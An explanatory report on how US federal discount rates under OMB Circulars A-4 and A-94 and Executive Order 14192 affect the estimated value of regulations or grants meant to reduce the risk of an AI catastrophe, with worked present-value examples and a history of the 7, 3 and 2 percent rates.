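# Discount rates in US regulatory guidance and the value of preventing an AI catastrophe within decades

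## What discounting is and what is being valued

Discounting converts a future cost or benefit into its value today. US federal agencies discount whenever they compare a regulation's costs and benefits, because the two seldom fall in the same year. For example, a company might pay now for a safety test that prevents an accident ten or thirty years later. The discount rate is the annual percentage by which the agency reduces the later amount.

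The choice of discount rate affects the estimated value of any rule meant to lower the risk of an AI catastrophe, an event caused by advanced AI that kills a large share of humanity or all of it. Such a rule costs money from the day it takes effect, but its benefit is a lower probability of enormous harm at some uncertain date in the coming decades. The further off that date is, the more the rule's value today depends on the rate.

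### Regulatory analysis and Circular A-4

In a regulatory impact analysis, an agency describes a proposed rule and its alternatives and estimates the benefits and costs of each. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the Executive Office of the President that prepares the president's budget, writes the instructions for these analyses. OMB's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews agencies' draft rules and the accompanying analyses. When OMB (2023) explained a revision of its instructions, it said that analysis helps policymakers reach sound decisions and helps the public and the other branches of government understand what those decisions will do.

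OMB has issued guidance of this kind since the 1980s, and Circular A-4 is its present form. Circular A-4 (2003) prescribed rates of 3 and 7 percent. Circular A-4 (2023), which OMB revoked in 2025, set a rate of 2 percent, with lower rates for the distant future. An older companion, Circular A-94, covers federal programs more broadly. OMB's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) put its 1992 text back in force. That text is useful for definitions because it has a glossary and a worked example.

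### Discount factor and present value

The arithmetic is compound interest run backwards. At a discount rate r, one dollar in year t is worth this much today:

1 / (1 + r)^t

That number is the discount factor for year t. Multiplying a future amount by its discount factor gives its present value. A benefit of $1 million that arrives in ten years has a present value of about $820,000 at 2 percent, $744,000 at 3 percent and $508,000 at 7 percent. Someone who invested $508,000 at 7 percent a year would have about $1 million after ten years, and in that sense the two sums are equivalent.

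Most rules produce costs and benefits over multiple years, so the analyst discounts each year's amount separately and adds up the results. OMB's *Guidelines and Discount Rates for Benefit-Cost Analysis of Federal Programs* (1992) gives the example of a ten-year program with total costs of $140, most of them in the first five years, and total benefits of $230, nearly all from the fifth year on. Without discounting, the net benefit is $90. At 7 percent, the present value is $106.40 for the costs and $142.41 for the benefits, so the net present value is $36.01. At 2 percent, the net present value is about $70.70, nearly twice as much. The higher rate reduces the benefits more than the costs because the benefits come later, and the benefits of a rule against a future catastrophe come even later relative to its costs.

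In its 1992 circular, OMB uses net present value as the standard test and generally considers a program worth having only if that value is positive. OMB also asks agencies to discount benefits that have no dollar value, so an agency that counted lives instead of dollars would still need a discount rate.

The factors above treat every amount as arriving on the last day of the year. If costs and benefits flow steadily through the year, OMB recommends mid-year factors, which at 7 percent are 3.4 percent higher (the square root of 1.07 is 1.034). This difference is negligible next to the uncertainty over which decade a catastrophe might fall in.

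### Real and nominal rates

A dollar in 2046 will probably buy less than a dollar in 2026, but inflation is not what the discount rate is for. Economists keep the two apart by distinguishing real amounts, in dollars of constant purchasing power, from nominal amounts, in the dollars that people will actually hand over in the future year. Interest rates come in the same two kinds. A real rate is approximately the nominal rate minus inflation. For the exact figure, OMB gives the formula in the 1992 glossary:

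real rate = (1 + nominal rate) / (1 + inflation rate) − 1

The rates of 2, 3 and 7 percent in the two versions of Circular A-4 are all real, meaning that they exclude inflation. OMB (2023), for instance, derived its 2 percent from inflation-adjusted Treasury yields. Comparing 7 percent with the return on an ordinary investment account therefore requires adding inflation first. If prices rise 2 percent a year, a real return of 7 percent is a nominal return of about 9.1 percent.

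The 1992 circular forbids analysts to combine real and nominal values in one analysis, since doing so can cause large errors. OMB (2026), in its yearly table of Treasury interest rates, puts the ten-year rate at 3.7 percent in nominal terms and 1.6 percent in real terms. (OMB says in the same memorandum that agencies should not use these rates for regulatory analysis. They serve here only to illustrate the difference between nominal and real rates.) At the real rate, a benefit received in ten years and worth $1 million in today's purchasing power has a present value of about $853,000. Discounting it at the nominal rate gives about $695,000, which is too low because it deducts inflation from a sum already stated in today's purchasing power. Over thirty years, at OMB's rates of 2.0 percent real and 4.1 percent nominal, the correct figure is about $552,000 and the mistaken one about $300,000.

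An analyst can also work in nominal terms throughout, restating the ten-year benefit as roughly $1.23 million in future dollars and discounting it at 3.7 percent to get $853,000 again. But real rates are the natural choice for long horizons, because the nominal method requires an inflation forecast, which OMB advises analysts to avoid where they can, and the figures agencies use for the value of saving lives are already in constant dollars.

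### From a cut in risk to a sum of money

Before an agency can discount avoided deaths in dollars, it needs a dollar value for them. Agencies use the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the total many people would pay for small cuts in their risk of death that together save one life in expectation. *Pricing lives for corporate and governmental risk decisions* gives the example of 10,000 people who each face a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, so that on average one of them will die. If each would pay $900 to remove that risk, the VSL is $9 million, although nobody has put that price on their own life.

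Economists estimate what people would pay by asking them or by observing their behavior. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter by Shulman and Thornley, argues that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies far more spending on catastrophic risks. The evidence it mentions includes purchases of bike helmets and smoke alarms, and the extra wages people earn in dangerous jobs. American agencies rely mainly on the wage evidence, and their central figures are similar. For 2021, the Department of Transportation used $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million, while the Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Health and Human Services both used central figures of around $12 million.

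Agencies update these values over time. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* says that the department has published guidance since 1993 and planned, from 2013, to adjust it every year for prices and real incomes. Agencies also sometimes change their methods. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026) withdrew VSL guidance it had issued less than two years before and returned to its earlier approach, on the ground that other federal agencies use consistent methods. The change concerned how to estimate the VSL, which the commission still describes as a widely used parameter in benefit-cost analysis.

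Converting a reduction in the probability of catastrophe into a sum of money takes a few multiplications. Shulman and Thornley do this for a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, but the steps are the same for AI alone.

1. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. With a world population under 9 billion and equal risk for everyone, an American's chance of dying if it happens is at least 5/9.
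2. They assume that the package lowers the probability of such a catastrophe over a decade by 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000. Each American's risk of death then falls by at least 0.055 percentage points.
3. Across 330 million Americans that makes 181,500 lives saved in expectation.
4. At the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, $7 million a life, the benefit is $1.27 trillion before discounting.

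The figure of 181,500 lives saved is an expected value. The package has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing such a catastrophe, which would save more than 180 million Americans. Cost-benefit analysis values this chance the same as saving 181,500 people separately, much as it would value a rule that slightly reduced everyone's risk of a car crash.

The VSL seems usable for the measure in the example above, even if it was never meant for extinction. *Averting Catastrophes that Kill* describes the VSL as a local measure, valid for small changes in risk, and notes that people would presumably pay much more than it implies to escape certain or highly probable death. This limit depends on how much each person's risk changes, not on how many people would die together. In the example, each person's risk changes by 5.5 in 10,000 over ten years, or about half of 1 in 10,000 per year, and Shulman and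 Thornley report that VSL studies often concern risks of around 1 in 10,000. The VSL would be much less reliable for a measure that removed a ten percent chance of everyone's death, and would probably give too low a figure.

Shulman and Thornley also count only American lives. That fits the 1992 circular, in which OMB tells analysts to focus on US citizens and report effects abroad separately. Including the rest of the world would make the benefit many times larger.

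### Dating the benefit

The benefit belongs to the year the deaths would have happened, not the year the agency issues the rule or a company installs the safeguard. If a safeguard installed in 2027 prevents a catastrophe in 2045, the analyst discounts the value of the lives saved from 2045. The analyst need not discount the survivors' later years separately, because what people will pay to avoid dying in 2045 already reflects everything they would lose, including their remaining years.

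Shulman and Thornley assume that the whole cost falls at the start of the decade and the whole reduction in risk comes at the end. They call this conservative, since some of the catastrophes would have come sooner. At a 7 percent discount rate, the discount factor for year ten is 0.508, which reduces the $1.27 trillion to $646 billion.

A fuller calculation spreads the reduction over the years in which it occurs. The share of the total that falls in each future year is the measure's timing profile, and the present value is the sum, over all years t, of

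(cut in probability in year t) × (deaths if the catastrophe happens in year t) × VSL × 1 / (1 + r)^t

Here the cut in probability refers to a catastrophe in that particular year, so an analyst does not count the same averted catastrophe twice.

### How the gap between rates grows

If the death toll and the VSL are the same at every rate, the discount rate r affects only the last term of the formula. For harm in year t, the result at 2 percent is therefore (1.07 / 1.02)^t times the result at 7 percent, regardless of how many people would die or what a statistical life is worth. This ratio grows by about 4.9 percent with every year of delay.

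| Years until the harm | $1 at 2 percent | $1 at 3 percent | $1 at 7 percent | Value at 2 percent relative to 7 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $0.906 | $0.863 | $0.713 | 1.3 times |
| 10 | $0.820 | $0.744 | $0.508 | 1.6 times |
| 20 | $0.673 | $0.554 | $0.258 | 2.6 times |
| 30 | $0.552 | $0.412 | $0.131 | 4.2 times |
| 50 | $0.372 | $0.228 | $0.034 | 11 times |
| 100 | $0.138 | $0.052 | $0.001 | about 120 times |

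The choice between these rates affects present value less over five years than the choice between the Department of Transportation's low and central values of a statistical life (VSL), but over a century it matters more than almost any plausible disagreement about the VSL.

Whether a higher discount rate makes a measure fail therefore depends on how far away the catastrophe is and how much the measure's benefits exceed its costs at the lower rate. For example, a measure might have all its costs at the start and benefits worth three times those costs at 2 percent. If the catastrophe would have come in year 10, the benefits at 7 percent are still about 1.9 times the costs. If it would have come in year 30, they are only about 0.7 times the costs, and the measure fails. At 7 percent, the benefits equal the costs when the catastrophe is about 23 years away.

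## Which discount rate an agency must use

An agency analyzing a new regulation today must calculate its net benefits at 3 percent and at 7 percent, because Circular A-4 (2003) is in force and requires both rates. The two results can disagree. The measure described above, whose benefits in year 30 are worth three times its costs at 2 percent, has benefits worth about 2.2 times its costs at 3 percent but less than its costs at 7 percent. An agency proposing it as a rule in mid-2024 would have used 2 percent and reported that the benefits clearly exceeded the costs.

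Circular A-94 covers grants and other federal spending, and its only benefit-cost discount rate is now 7 percent. An analyst valuing an AI safety measure must therefore first determine whether it is a regulation or a spending program.

### How the rates changed

OMB sets these rates without a vote in Congress, so a new administration can change them quickly. Even the general duty to compare costs with benefits rests on executive orders, which Mondaq (2026) traces to Presidents Carter and Reagan. The current order is Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993. Circular A-4 tells agencies how to do the analysis it requires.

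OMB prescribed a 10 percent discount rate until October 1992, when it lowered the rate to 7 percent in Circular A-94, which then covered regulations as well as spending. Circular A-4 (2003) kept 7 percent for regulations and added a 3 percent rate, and agencies used both for two decades.

In April 2023, OMB published a draft revision of Circular A-4 with a default rate of 1.7 percent. After public comment, OMB raised the rate to 2.0 percent in the final text of November 9, 2023 (Febrizio, Hay and Xie 2025, *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). The new circular applied from March 1, 2024 to proposed rules and to direct final and interim final rules, which agencies issue without proposing them first. It applied to all other final rules from January 1, 2025.

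On January 31, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14192, "Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation." Its Section 6(b) required OMB's director to revoke the November 9, 2023 version of Circular A-4, along with its appendices and accompanying documents, and to reinstate the September 17, 2003 version. The director did so on February 12 in Memorandum M-25-15, according to the chronology in Yale Journal on Regulation's *Trump Regulatory Policy*. The 2 percent rate had applied to ordinary final rules for about six weeks.

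The table gives the real rates that applied after each change. The last two columns differ between February and April 2025 because OMB restored the older A-94 two months after it restored the older A-4.

| Date | Change | Rate for regulations | Rate for benefit-cost analysis of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before October 1992 | Earlier OMB guidance | 10 percent | 10 percent |
| October 29, 1992 | Circular A-94 | 7 percent | 7 percent |
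| September 17, 2003 | Circular A-4 (2003) | 3 and 7 percent | 7 percent |
| November 9, 2023 | Circular A-4 (2023) and a new A-94 | 2 percent, in stages from March 2024 | 2.0 or 3.1 percent |
| February 12, 2025 | OMB restores Circular A-4 (2003) | 3 and 7 percent | 2.0 or 3.1 percent |
| April 8, 2025 | OMB restores the 1992 A-94 | 3 and 7 percent | 7 percent |

OMB does not seem to have proposed or issued anything newer as of early October 2026. A July 2026 copy of OMB's list of memoranda has no entry on Circular A-4 after M-25-15, though OMB could announce a draft in the Federal Register without a memorandum. A footnote in OIRA's *Accounting Methods under Executive Order 14192* also gives the old rates, 3 and 7 percent, as the ones Circular A-4 requires.

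Agencies have not always updated their software to match the required discount rate. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a tool called COBRA that estimates the health benefits of cleaner air, with a default rate of 2 percent. In the fall of 2025, EPA changed the tool's question-and-answer page to tell staff to use 3 and 7 percent. The Environmental Data and Governance Initiative (EDGI), which tracks changes to federal websites, reports in *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* that the default was still 2 percent and that staff had to enter the other rates by hand until EPA updated the software. Anyone who borrows a model or a benefit estimate from 2024 or early 2025 should check which rate it uses.

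### The dispute over the revocation

OMB took seven months to finalize Circular A-4 (2023) after releasing the draft. It revoked the final text twelve days after the president's order, which left little time for outside review. Some critics think the law required such a review.

Their argument rests on the Regulatory Right-to-Know Act, which Congress passed in 2000. According to Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Quick Takes*, the Act requires OMB to follow specific steps, including peer review, when it issues guidance on benefit-cost analysis. The 2023 text went through peer review, public comment and review by other agencies. If the Act also covers a return to older guidance, OMB should have put the 2003 text through peer review again before reinstating it. EDGI makes the same objection and adds that nearly ten months after the order, OMB had not called for peer review or public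 comment.

Defenders of the revocation have mostly addressed the quality of the 2023 text. CPAC's Center for Regulatory Freedom, a conservative advocacy group, argues that OMB under President Biden ignored criticism from academic experts and regulated businesses. The group had petitioned OMB to reopen the reform of Circular A-4 on January 28, 2025, three days before the order.

The peer reviewers give this complaint some support. OMB had hired a contractor, ICF International, to help choose the reviewers and organize their work, according to *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4*, a synopsis by Blomquist, one of the reviewers. Blomquist concluded that the reviewers mostly found several of the controversial updates ill-advised. OMB had asked about several topics, including the discount rate, so this conclusion does not by itself count against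 2 percent. Another reviewer, Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, supports a revision with some caveats.

None of this resolves the legal objection, because a poor response to reviewers in 2023 would not excuse OMB from a peer review in 2025. OMB could argue that the Act applies only to new guidance and not to a text that agencies had already used for twenty years, but it does not appear to have done so publicly. Despite the dispute, agencies must use rates of 3 and 7 percent unless a court sets the memorandum aside or OMB replaces it.

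### Research grants and other spending

Suppose the government wants better methods for detecting dangerous behavior in AI systems. It could require AI companies to develop them, which would be a regulation under Circular A-4. It could also pay universities to do the work, which would be spending under Circular A-94. OMB (2023) announced a new A-94 that November and described it as guidance on benefit-cost and cost-effectiveness analysis of federal spending.

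That new version set its own benefit-cost rates in OMB's *Appendix D* (2023). The rate was 2.0 percent if the analyst had already converted uncertain benefits into certainty equivalents, the guaranteed amounts that people would value equally. Otherwise it was 3.1 percent, which included a risk premium of 1.1 points. OMB planned to update these figures in 2026, but on April 8, 2025, it revoked the 2023 circular with its appendices A, B and D and reinstated the text of October 29, 1992. The revocation memorandum contains no rate, so an analyst has to find the 7 percent in the 1992 text.

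The same safety benefit can therefore look worse as a grant than as a rule. Take a program that costs $100 million now and prevents expected harm worth $300 million in twenty years:

- At the 7 percent that now applies to spending, the benefit is worth about $78 million today, and the program fails.
- As a regulation with the same cost and effect, it would fail at 7 percent but pass at 3 percent, where the benefit is worth about $166 million.
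- Under the 2023 version of A-94, the benefit would have been worth about $163 million at 3.1 percent or $202 million at 2.0 percent, and the program would have passed either way.

The harm is the same in both cases. The gap comes entirely from the circulars, so it would be a poor reason to prefer a mandate to a grant. An agency comparing the two should show both at the same rate, in addition to whatever its circular requires.

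### Why the yearly Treasury rates do not apply

OMB kept Appendix C of Circular A-94, the yearly table of Treasury interest rates. The real rates for 2026 run from 1.1 percent for three years to 2.0 percent for twenty or thirty years, and OMB allows the thirty-year rate for longer projects. An analyst could easily mistake these for the official rates for discounting a distant catastrophe, because they are the most recent federal discount rates, they cover long horizons, and at twenty and thirty years they happen to equal the 2 percent rate that OMB revoked.

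OMB's *Discount Rates for Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Federal Programs* (2026), the notice that sets this year's rates through December, restricts them to cost-effectiveness analysis, including lease-or-buy decisions. It excludes their use in regulatory analysis and in benefit-cost analysis of public investment.

The restriction makes sense given what the rates measure. When an agency decides whether to lease or buy a building, it gets the use of a building either way and only the timing of the government's payments differs, so the government's borrowing cost is a natural way to compare them. A rule to prevent an AI catastrophe imposes costs on companies and benefits the public, so the question is how society should weigh those costs and benefits over time. The Treasury's borrowing cost may be relevant evidence (OMB used Treasury yields to derive its 2 percent rate in 2023), but under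 the circulars now in force it does not determine the discount rate for such a rule.

In AI policy, the Appendix C rates are correct only for narrow questions, such as whether an agency that has already decided to run a set of safety tests should buy or lease the computers for them. The rates can't be used to decide whether the tests are worth running. In the grant example above, an analyst who used the twenty-year Treasury rate would value the benefit at $202 million instead of $78 million and wrongly report that the grant passes.

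### The regulatory budget under Executive Order 14192

A rule that passes a benefit-cost test at both required rates may still face other limits. Besides restoring the old circular, Executive Order 14192 requires agencies to eliminate ten existing regulations for every new one they issue, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (2026). The order also puts agencies on a regulatory budget, which limits the total cost their new rules may add, net of savings from rules they repeal or relax.

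The budget needs a common unit, because some costs recur every year while others occur once. OIRA converts everything into 2024 dollars and, unless an agency gives a specific reason otherwise, assumes that every action's effects last forever. It then applies a 7 percent rate. A constant yearly amount that never ends has a present value equal to that amount divided by the rate, so the conversion takes one step in either direction:

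present value = yearly amount / 0.07

At a 7 percent discount rate, the cost of a new rule that imposes $200 million a year has a present value of about $2.9 billion. If an agency delays another requirement by one year and saves companies $200 million once, that saving is worth only $14 million a year ($200 million × 0.07). The delay therefore cannot offset the new rule, even though the two amounts are equal in the first year. OIRA also discounts for the starting date, so it counts a cost of $200 million a year that begins in 2027 as $163 million, after three years of discounting at 7 percent.

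OIRA justifies using 7 percent alone here by the timing of costs and savings. In an ordinary benefit-cost analysis, benefits rarely arrive much before costs, so a high rate tends to count against the rule. When OIRA compares the cost of one action with the savings from another, either could come first, so a high rate does not generally favor one over the other. This seems right about timing, but the rate still matters when an agency offsets a permanent cost with a temporary saving. To offset $200 million a year forever, an agency would need a one-time saving of $2.9 billion at 7 percent and about $6.7 billion at 3 percent. The higher rate makes a permanent new rule easier to offset this way, so in this case 7 percent could help an AI safety rule.

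The regulatory budget does not count benefits. OIRA classifies an action as regulatory if its total resource costs are above zero and as deregulatory if they are below zero. Two AI testing rules that each cost companies $200 million a year would use the same amount of an agency's budget, even if one prevented nothing and the other had the $1.27 trillion benefit that Shulman and Thornley calculate for their package. Changing the discount rate from 7 to 2 percent would raise the second rule's estimated benefits in the benefit-cost analysis but would not change its position in the budget, so the agency would still have to find offsetting savings and ten regulations to eliminate.

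OIRA also generally counts a new requirement only if it is significant, but it counts a cost-cutting action of any size. It says it chose this approach partly to encourage agencies to remove unnecessary burdens. For example, The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* (2026) describes a proposal by four financial regulators to loosen their guidance on how banks manage outside suppliers, with comments due by November 16, 2026. OIRA found the proposal not significant under Executive Order 12866, but the regulators expect it to qualify as deregulatory under Executive Order 14192.

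### Benefits without a dollar value

The discount rate matters even less if an agency declines to put a rule's benefits into dollars. EPA did this in its January 15, 2026 rule setting emission limits for new stationary turbines. According to Mondaq, EPA argued that its usual dollar figures for avoided illness and death conveyed more certainty than the evidence justified. The agency has stopped producing them while it looks for other methods. It still estimated the change in pollution, such as a reduction of 15 to 296 tons of nitrogen oxides in 2032.

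A *New York Times* headline said EPA had valued human life at zero dollars, and a law professor called the new position nihilistic. According to Mondaq, much of this criticism is legally misplaced. The relevant part of the Clean Air Act tells EPA to base its limits on the best technology that companies have adequately demonstrated, taking its cost into account. It does not require EPA to weigh that cost against the dollar value of health benefits, as a federal appeals court confirmed in 1973. When EPA first proposed the turbine limits under President Biden, it also said it was not comparing costs with monetized benefits. The missing dollar figures therefore did not determine how strict the limits would be.

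They could still matter a great deal for a rule on AI. EPA's argument about false certainty would apply more strongly to an AI catastrophe than to air pollution, because researchers have decades of data on what dirty air does to people and no comparable data on how often advanced AI causes mass death. An agency that followed EPA's example might report only how many AI systems companies would test under the rule. Its analysis would list the rule's costs in dollars beside a benefit with no dollar value, and would look the same with a discount rate of 2 percent as with one of 7 percent.

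For a benefit that arrives in year ten, as in Shulman and Thornley's calculation, raising the discount rate from 2 percent to 7 percent lowers the present value by 38 percent, while leaving the benefit out of the dollar totals removes all of it.

A less drastic option is for the agency to report expected lives saved and the cost of each, without putting a price on a life. The discount rate would still matter. If Shulman and Thornley's package cost $100 billion today (an illustrative figure) and saved its 181,500 expected lives in year ten, the cost per discounted life would be about $740,000 at 3 percent and $1.08 million at 7 percent. Readers could compare either figure with whatever value of a life they consider reasonable.

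OMB's choice of whose lives to count can also matter more than its choice of discount rate. Febrizio and colleagues note that Circular A-4 (2023) directed agencies to include effects on noncitizens living abroad in some cases. Under the 2003 text, agencies are to focus on US citizens and residents again and report foreign effects separately. Americans are about 4 percent of the world's population, so if an analyst valued every life equally, the deaths in an extinction event would be valued about 25 times higher worldwide than for Americans alone. Lowering the discount rate from 7 to 2 percent makes that large a difference only for harm at least about 67 years away.

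### AI measures outside the circular

Some measures need no discount rate because no one has to write a benefit-cost analysis for them. These include acts of Congress, state laws and voluntary commitments by AI companies, which are not federal regulations. Even for federal regulations, Executive Order 12866 requires a full analysis mainly when the annual effect on the economy is $100 million or more. A rule that makes a few AI developers report their safety tests could easily cost less than that. But OIRA counts benefits as well as costs toward the threshold, so an agency that put a dollar value on a lower risk of catastrophe might push such a rule above it.

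Executive Order 12866 also exempts rules that concern a military or foreign affairs function of the United States. A rule on how the armed forces use AI would probably qualify, and one that carries out an international agreement to limit AI development might. But the exemption excludes rules on importing and exporting non-defense goods, so it does not cover limits on selling commercial AI chips abroad. Executive Order 14192 has a broader exemption that includes national security, so an export rule could avoid that order's ten-for-one requirement but still need a benefit-cost analysis.

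Independent commissions such as the Federal Trade Commission used to be outside this system and could issue rules without sending them to OIRA. A February 2025 executive order brought such commissions under OIRA's review, and OMB issued interim guidance on the change that April.

Repealing a safety rule may require less analysis than adopting one. In October 2025, OMB issued guidance to speed up its review of deregulatory actions, with a deadline of 14 or 28 days depending on the action's complexity. According to the National Law Review, OMB now presumes that these actions are exempt from certain consultation and analytical requirements in other executive orders. If an agency adopted a rule on AI testing and later withdrew it, the public might see a detailed estimate of the rule's benefits at adoption but a much less detailed account of the benefits lost at withdrawal.

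## Where the 7, 3 and 2 percent rates come from

OMB's 3 and 2 percent rates are estimates, made twenty years apart, of the return people can safely earn by saving money instead of spending it. The 7 percent rate is an estimate of the return on private investment. In 2003, OMB told agencies to use both 3 and 7 percent because it was unsure how much of a rule's cost would come out of investment.

### Lost consumption and lost investment

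Suppose a rule costs $100 today. If households bear the cost through higher prices, they lose $100 of consumption. To make up for that loss later, they would want $100 plus some percentage for each year they wait. That percentage is the consumption rate, which OMB calls the social rate of time preference. In its replies to comments on the 2023 revision, OMB says this rate is above zero because people expect to be richer later, when an extra dollar will matter less to them, and because they prefer to have good things sooner.

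OMB considers some of this impatience rational because a person might die before the benefit arrives, and it mentions the risk of society's extinction as another reason. Extinction risk is an odd component of a rate used to value measures against extinction, since those measures change the risk, but Treasury yields probably reflect very little of it.

If the $100 comes out of investment instead, society loses more. A company that pays for safety tests by not buying a machine also gives up the machine's yearly earnings, which would have gone partly to the owners and partly to the government in taxes. Both parts would have paid for something, so the full loss is the return before tax.

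Taxes, risk and market power keep the return to private capital well above the consumption rate. Without them, savers would move their money to wherever it earned more until the two rates were roughly equal. Because of the gap, an analyst needs some way to account for investment that a rule displaces.

### How OMB arrived at 7 percent

In 2003, OMB defined the 7 percent rate as the average before-tax return to private capital in the US economy (quoted in American Action Forum's *Comments for the Record*). This return is the yearly income from capital divided by the value of that capital. For example, business assets worth $50 trillion that earn $3.5 trillion a year before tax return 7 percent.

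The average return probably overstates the return on the investments a rule displaces. Companies tend to make their most profitable investments first, so the projects they drop when money is short are likely to earn less than average. OMB conceded this in 2023. It also noted that the measured return includes profits from market power and compensation for risk.

OMB's 7 percent is a before-tax rate. Cordes describes it as an after-tax rate and so calculates that it corresponds to a market interest rate of 14 percent before tax and inflation, which he considers too high for this century. Because OMB's rate is before tax, his calculation does not show that it is too high.

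### How OMB arrived at 3 and 2 percent

For the consumption rate, OMB uses the yield on long-term federal debt. A Treasury security is close to riskless, so its yield shows how much extra consumption a saver can get later by giving up consumption now. In 2003, OMB took the average yield on ten-year Treasury notes over thirty years, subtracted consumer price inflation, and got 3.1 percent, which it rounded to 3.

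The same calculation with data for 1993 to 2022 gives 1.4 percent. OMB changed the method before publishing its draft because the old one subtracted actual inflation from the yields on ordinary Treasury notes, which reflect the inflation that buyers expect. Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS) avoid this problem because the government adjusts their principal for inflation, so their yield is already real. OMB used TIPS yields for 2003 to 2022 and the old method for 1993 to 2002, which raised the average to 1.7 percent.

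The draft's 1.7 percent became 2.0 percent because OMB switched its measure of inflation from the consumer price index (CPI), which TIPS follow, to the price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE). Several commenters, including the Business Roundtable and other industry groups, argued that the PCE index is more accurate, partly because it better reflects how people switch to other goods when prices change. PCE inflation is usually lower than CPI inflation, so a bond that pays 1.7 percent above CPI inflation pays somewhat more above PCE inflation.

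OMB agreed and had to estimate the gap. The gap averaged 0.4 points over 1993 to 2022, but OMB wanted a forecast, so it used the average of eight forecasting models. That average was 0.29 points, almost identical to the average gap since 1978. In the appendix to the final circular, OMB (2023) therefore adds 0.3 points to 1.7 percent to get 2.0 percent.

The number of years in the average matters more than the choice of index, as the table shows.

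| Data and method | Real rate | Value today of $1 in year 30 |
|---|---|---|
| OMB's 2003 calculation | 3.1 percent | $0.40 |
| Same method, 1993 to 2022 | 1.4 percent | $0.66 |
| With TIPS yields from 2003 (the draft) | 1.7 percent | $0.60 |
| With the PCE adjustment (the final text) | 2.0 percent | $0.55 |
| Draft method, 35-year average | 2.0 percent | $0.55 |
| Draft method, 40-year average | 2.6 percent | $0.46 |
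| Draft method, 55-year average | 2.2 percent | $0.52 |

The last three rows omit the PCE adjustment, which would add 0.3 points to each. With that adjustment, a forty-year average would have been 2.9 percent, almost the old rate, because that period includes the high real yields of the 1980s. Going back much further lowers the average again. From 1900 to 2016, the worldwide average for relatively safe assets was about 0.8 percent, according to a study that OMB cites. OMB kept the thirty-year window as a compromise between following lasting changes in interest rates and ignoring temporary ones. That is reasonable, but the 2 percent rate depends partly on a convention about how far back to look.

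OMB could also have calculated a rate from assumptions about people's preferences and economic growth, which economists call the Ramsey approach. The British government does this. As Cordes explains, it starts with 1.5 percent for impatience and adds expected growth of 2 percent multiplied by 1.0, a measure of how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, for a total of 3.5 percent. OMB decided not to make this its default because economists disagree about the inputs and because safe interest rates do not seem to follow economic growth as the formula predicts.

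### The shadow price of capital

Circular A-4 (2023) dropped the 7 percent rate and accounted for lost investment with a multiplier called the shadow price of capital. The analyst multiplies any cost that displaces investment by this number to convert it into the consumption that the investment would have produced. Everything is then in units of consumption, so the analyst can discount it all at 2 percent. OMB had called this method analytically preferred since 1992, and it adopted 7 percent in 2003 as an approximation to it.

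To see where a multiplier comes from, take an investment of $100 that earns 7 percent. After one year the owners have $107 to spend, which is worth $104.90 today at 2 percent. Each dollar of lost investment therefore costs about $1.05 in consumption. If the owners reinvested everything and spent the money only after four years, the multiplier would be

(1.07 / 1.02)^4 = 1.21

The more detailed models behind OMB's figures include the wear on capital and usually assume that people save about a fifth of their income. Because people consume most of the returns as they arrive, the multiplier stays fairly low. Published estimates for an economy without foreign investment mostly fall between 1.1 and 1.3, and OMB chose 1.2. It also told agencies to use 1.0, meaning no adjustment, for the case where foreign investors replace any investment a rule displaces.

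The measure from the previous section costs $100 million and prevents expected harm worth $300 million. If its whole cost displaces investment, the multiplier raises that cost to $120 million and the analyst discounts the benefit at 2 percent. Under the older method, the cost stays at $100 million and the analyst discounts the benefit at 7 percent.

| Benefit arrives in | Benefit at 2 percent | Relative to a cost of $120 million | Benefit at 7 percent | Relative to a cost of $100 million |
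|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 10 | $246 million | 2.1 times | $153 million | 1.5 times |
| Year 30 | $166 million | 1.4 times | $39 million | 0.4 times |

The measure passes under both methods if the harm is ten years away. At thirty years, it passes with the multiplier but fails badly at 7 percent.

The methods give different results because the analyst applies the multiplier once, while the 7 percent rate compounds every year. Multiplying the cost by 1.2 lowers the ratio of benefits to costs by a sixth, whether the harm is ten years away or a hundred. Discounting at 7 percent instead of 2 percent lowers the ratio by 38 percent at ten years and by 76 percent at thirty. Over thirty years, this is equivalent to multiplying the cost by (1.07/1.02)^30, or 4.2. That multiplier would be right only if the owners reinvested every dollar of return for the full thirty years.

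OMB cites work by Li and Pizer showing that multiplying early costs by a shadow price has the same effect as raising the discount rate. In this example, the equivalent rate is about 3.9 percent for a benefit in year 10 and 2.6 percent for one in year 30. So even if every dollar of cost displaces investment, the appropriate rate for distant harm is much closer to 2 percent than to 7.

A rule can increase investment as well as reduce it, and an increase calls for a lower discount rate. OMB pointed out that the 2003 text had ignored this possibility. It therefore told agencies that used the 1.2 multiplier to test two extremes, one in which all the costs and none of the benefits fall on investment, and one in which all the benefits and none of the costs do. For harm in year 30, the measure's benefits are 1.4 times its costs in the first case, 2.0 times in the second, and 1.7 times with no adjustment.

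Whether an AI safety rule displaces investment or consumption depends on how companies pay for it. A developer that delays a data center to fund testing displaces investment, whereas one that raises its subscription prices mostly reduces its customers' consumption. An AI catastrophe would destroy investment as well as lives, but the VSL covers only what people would pay to avoid dying, so leaving the multiplier off the benefits is the cautious choice.

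Several commenters thought OMB's multipliers were too low. A group including Arthur Fraas and John Graham, a former head of OIRA, doubted that 1.0 was plausible because capital does not move freely enough between countries, and cited new limits on investment between the United States and China. OMB replied that capital had become more mobile since the research the group relied on, and that nobody had measured the effect of the new limits. It thought the true figure was probably closer to 1.0 than to 1.2.

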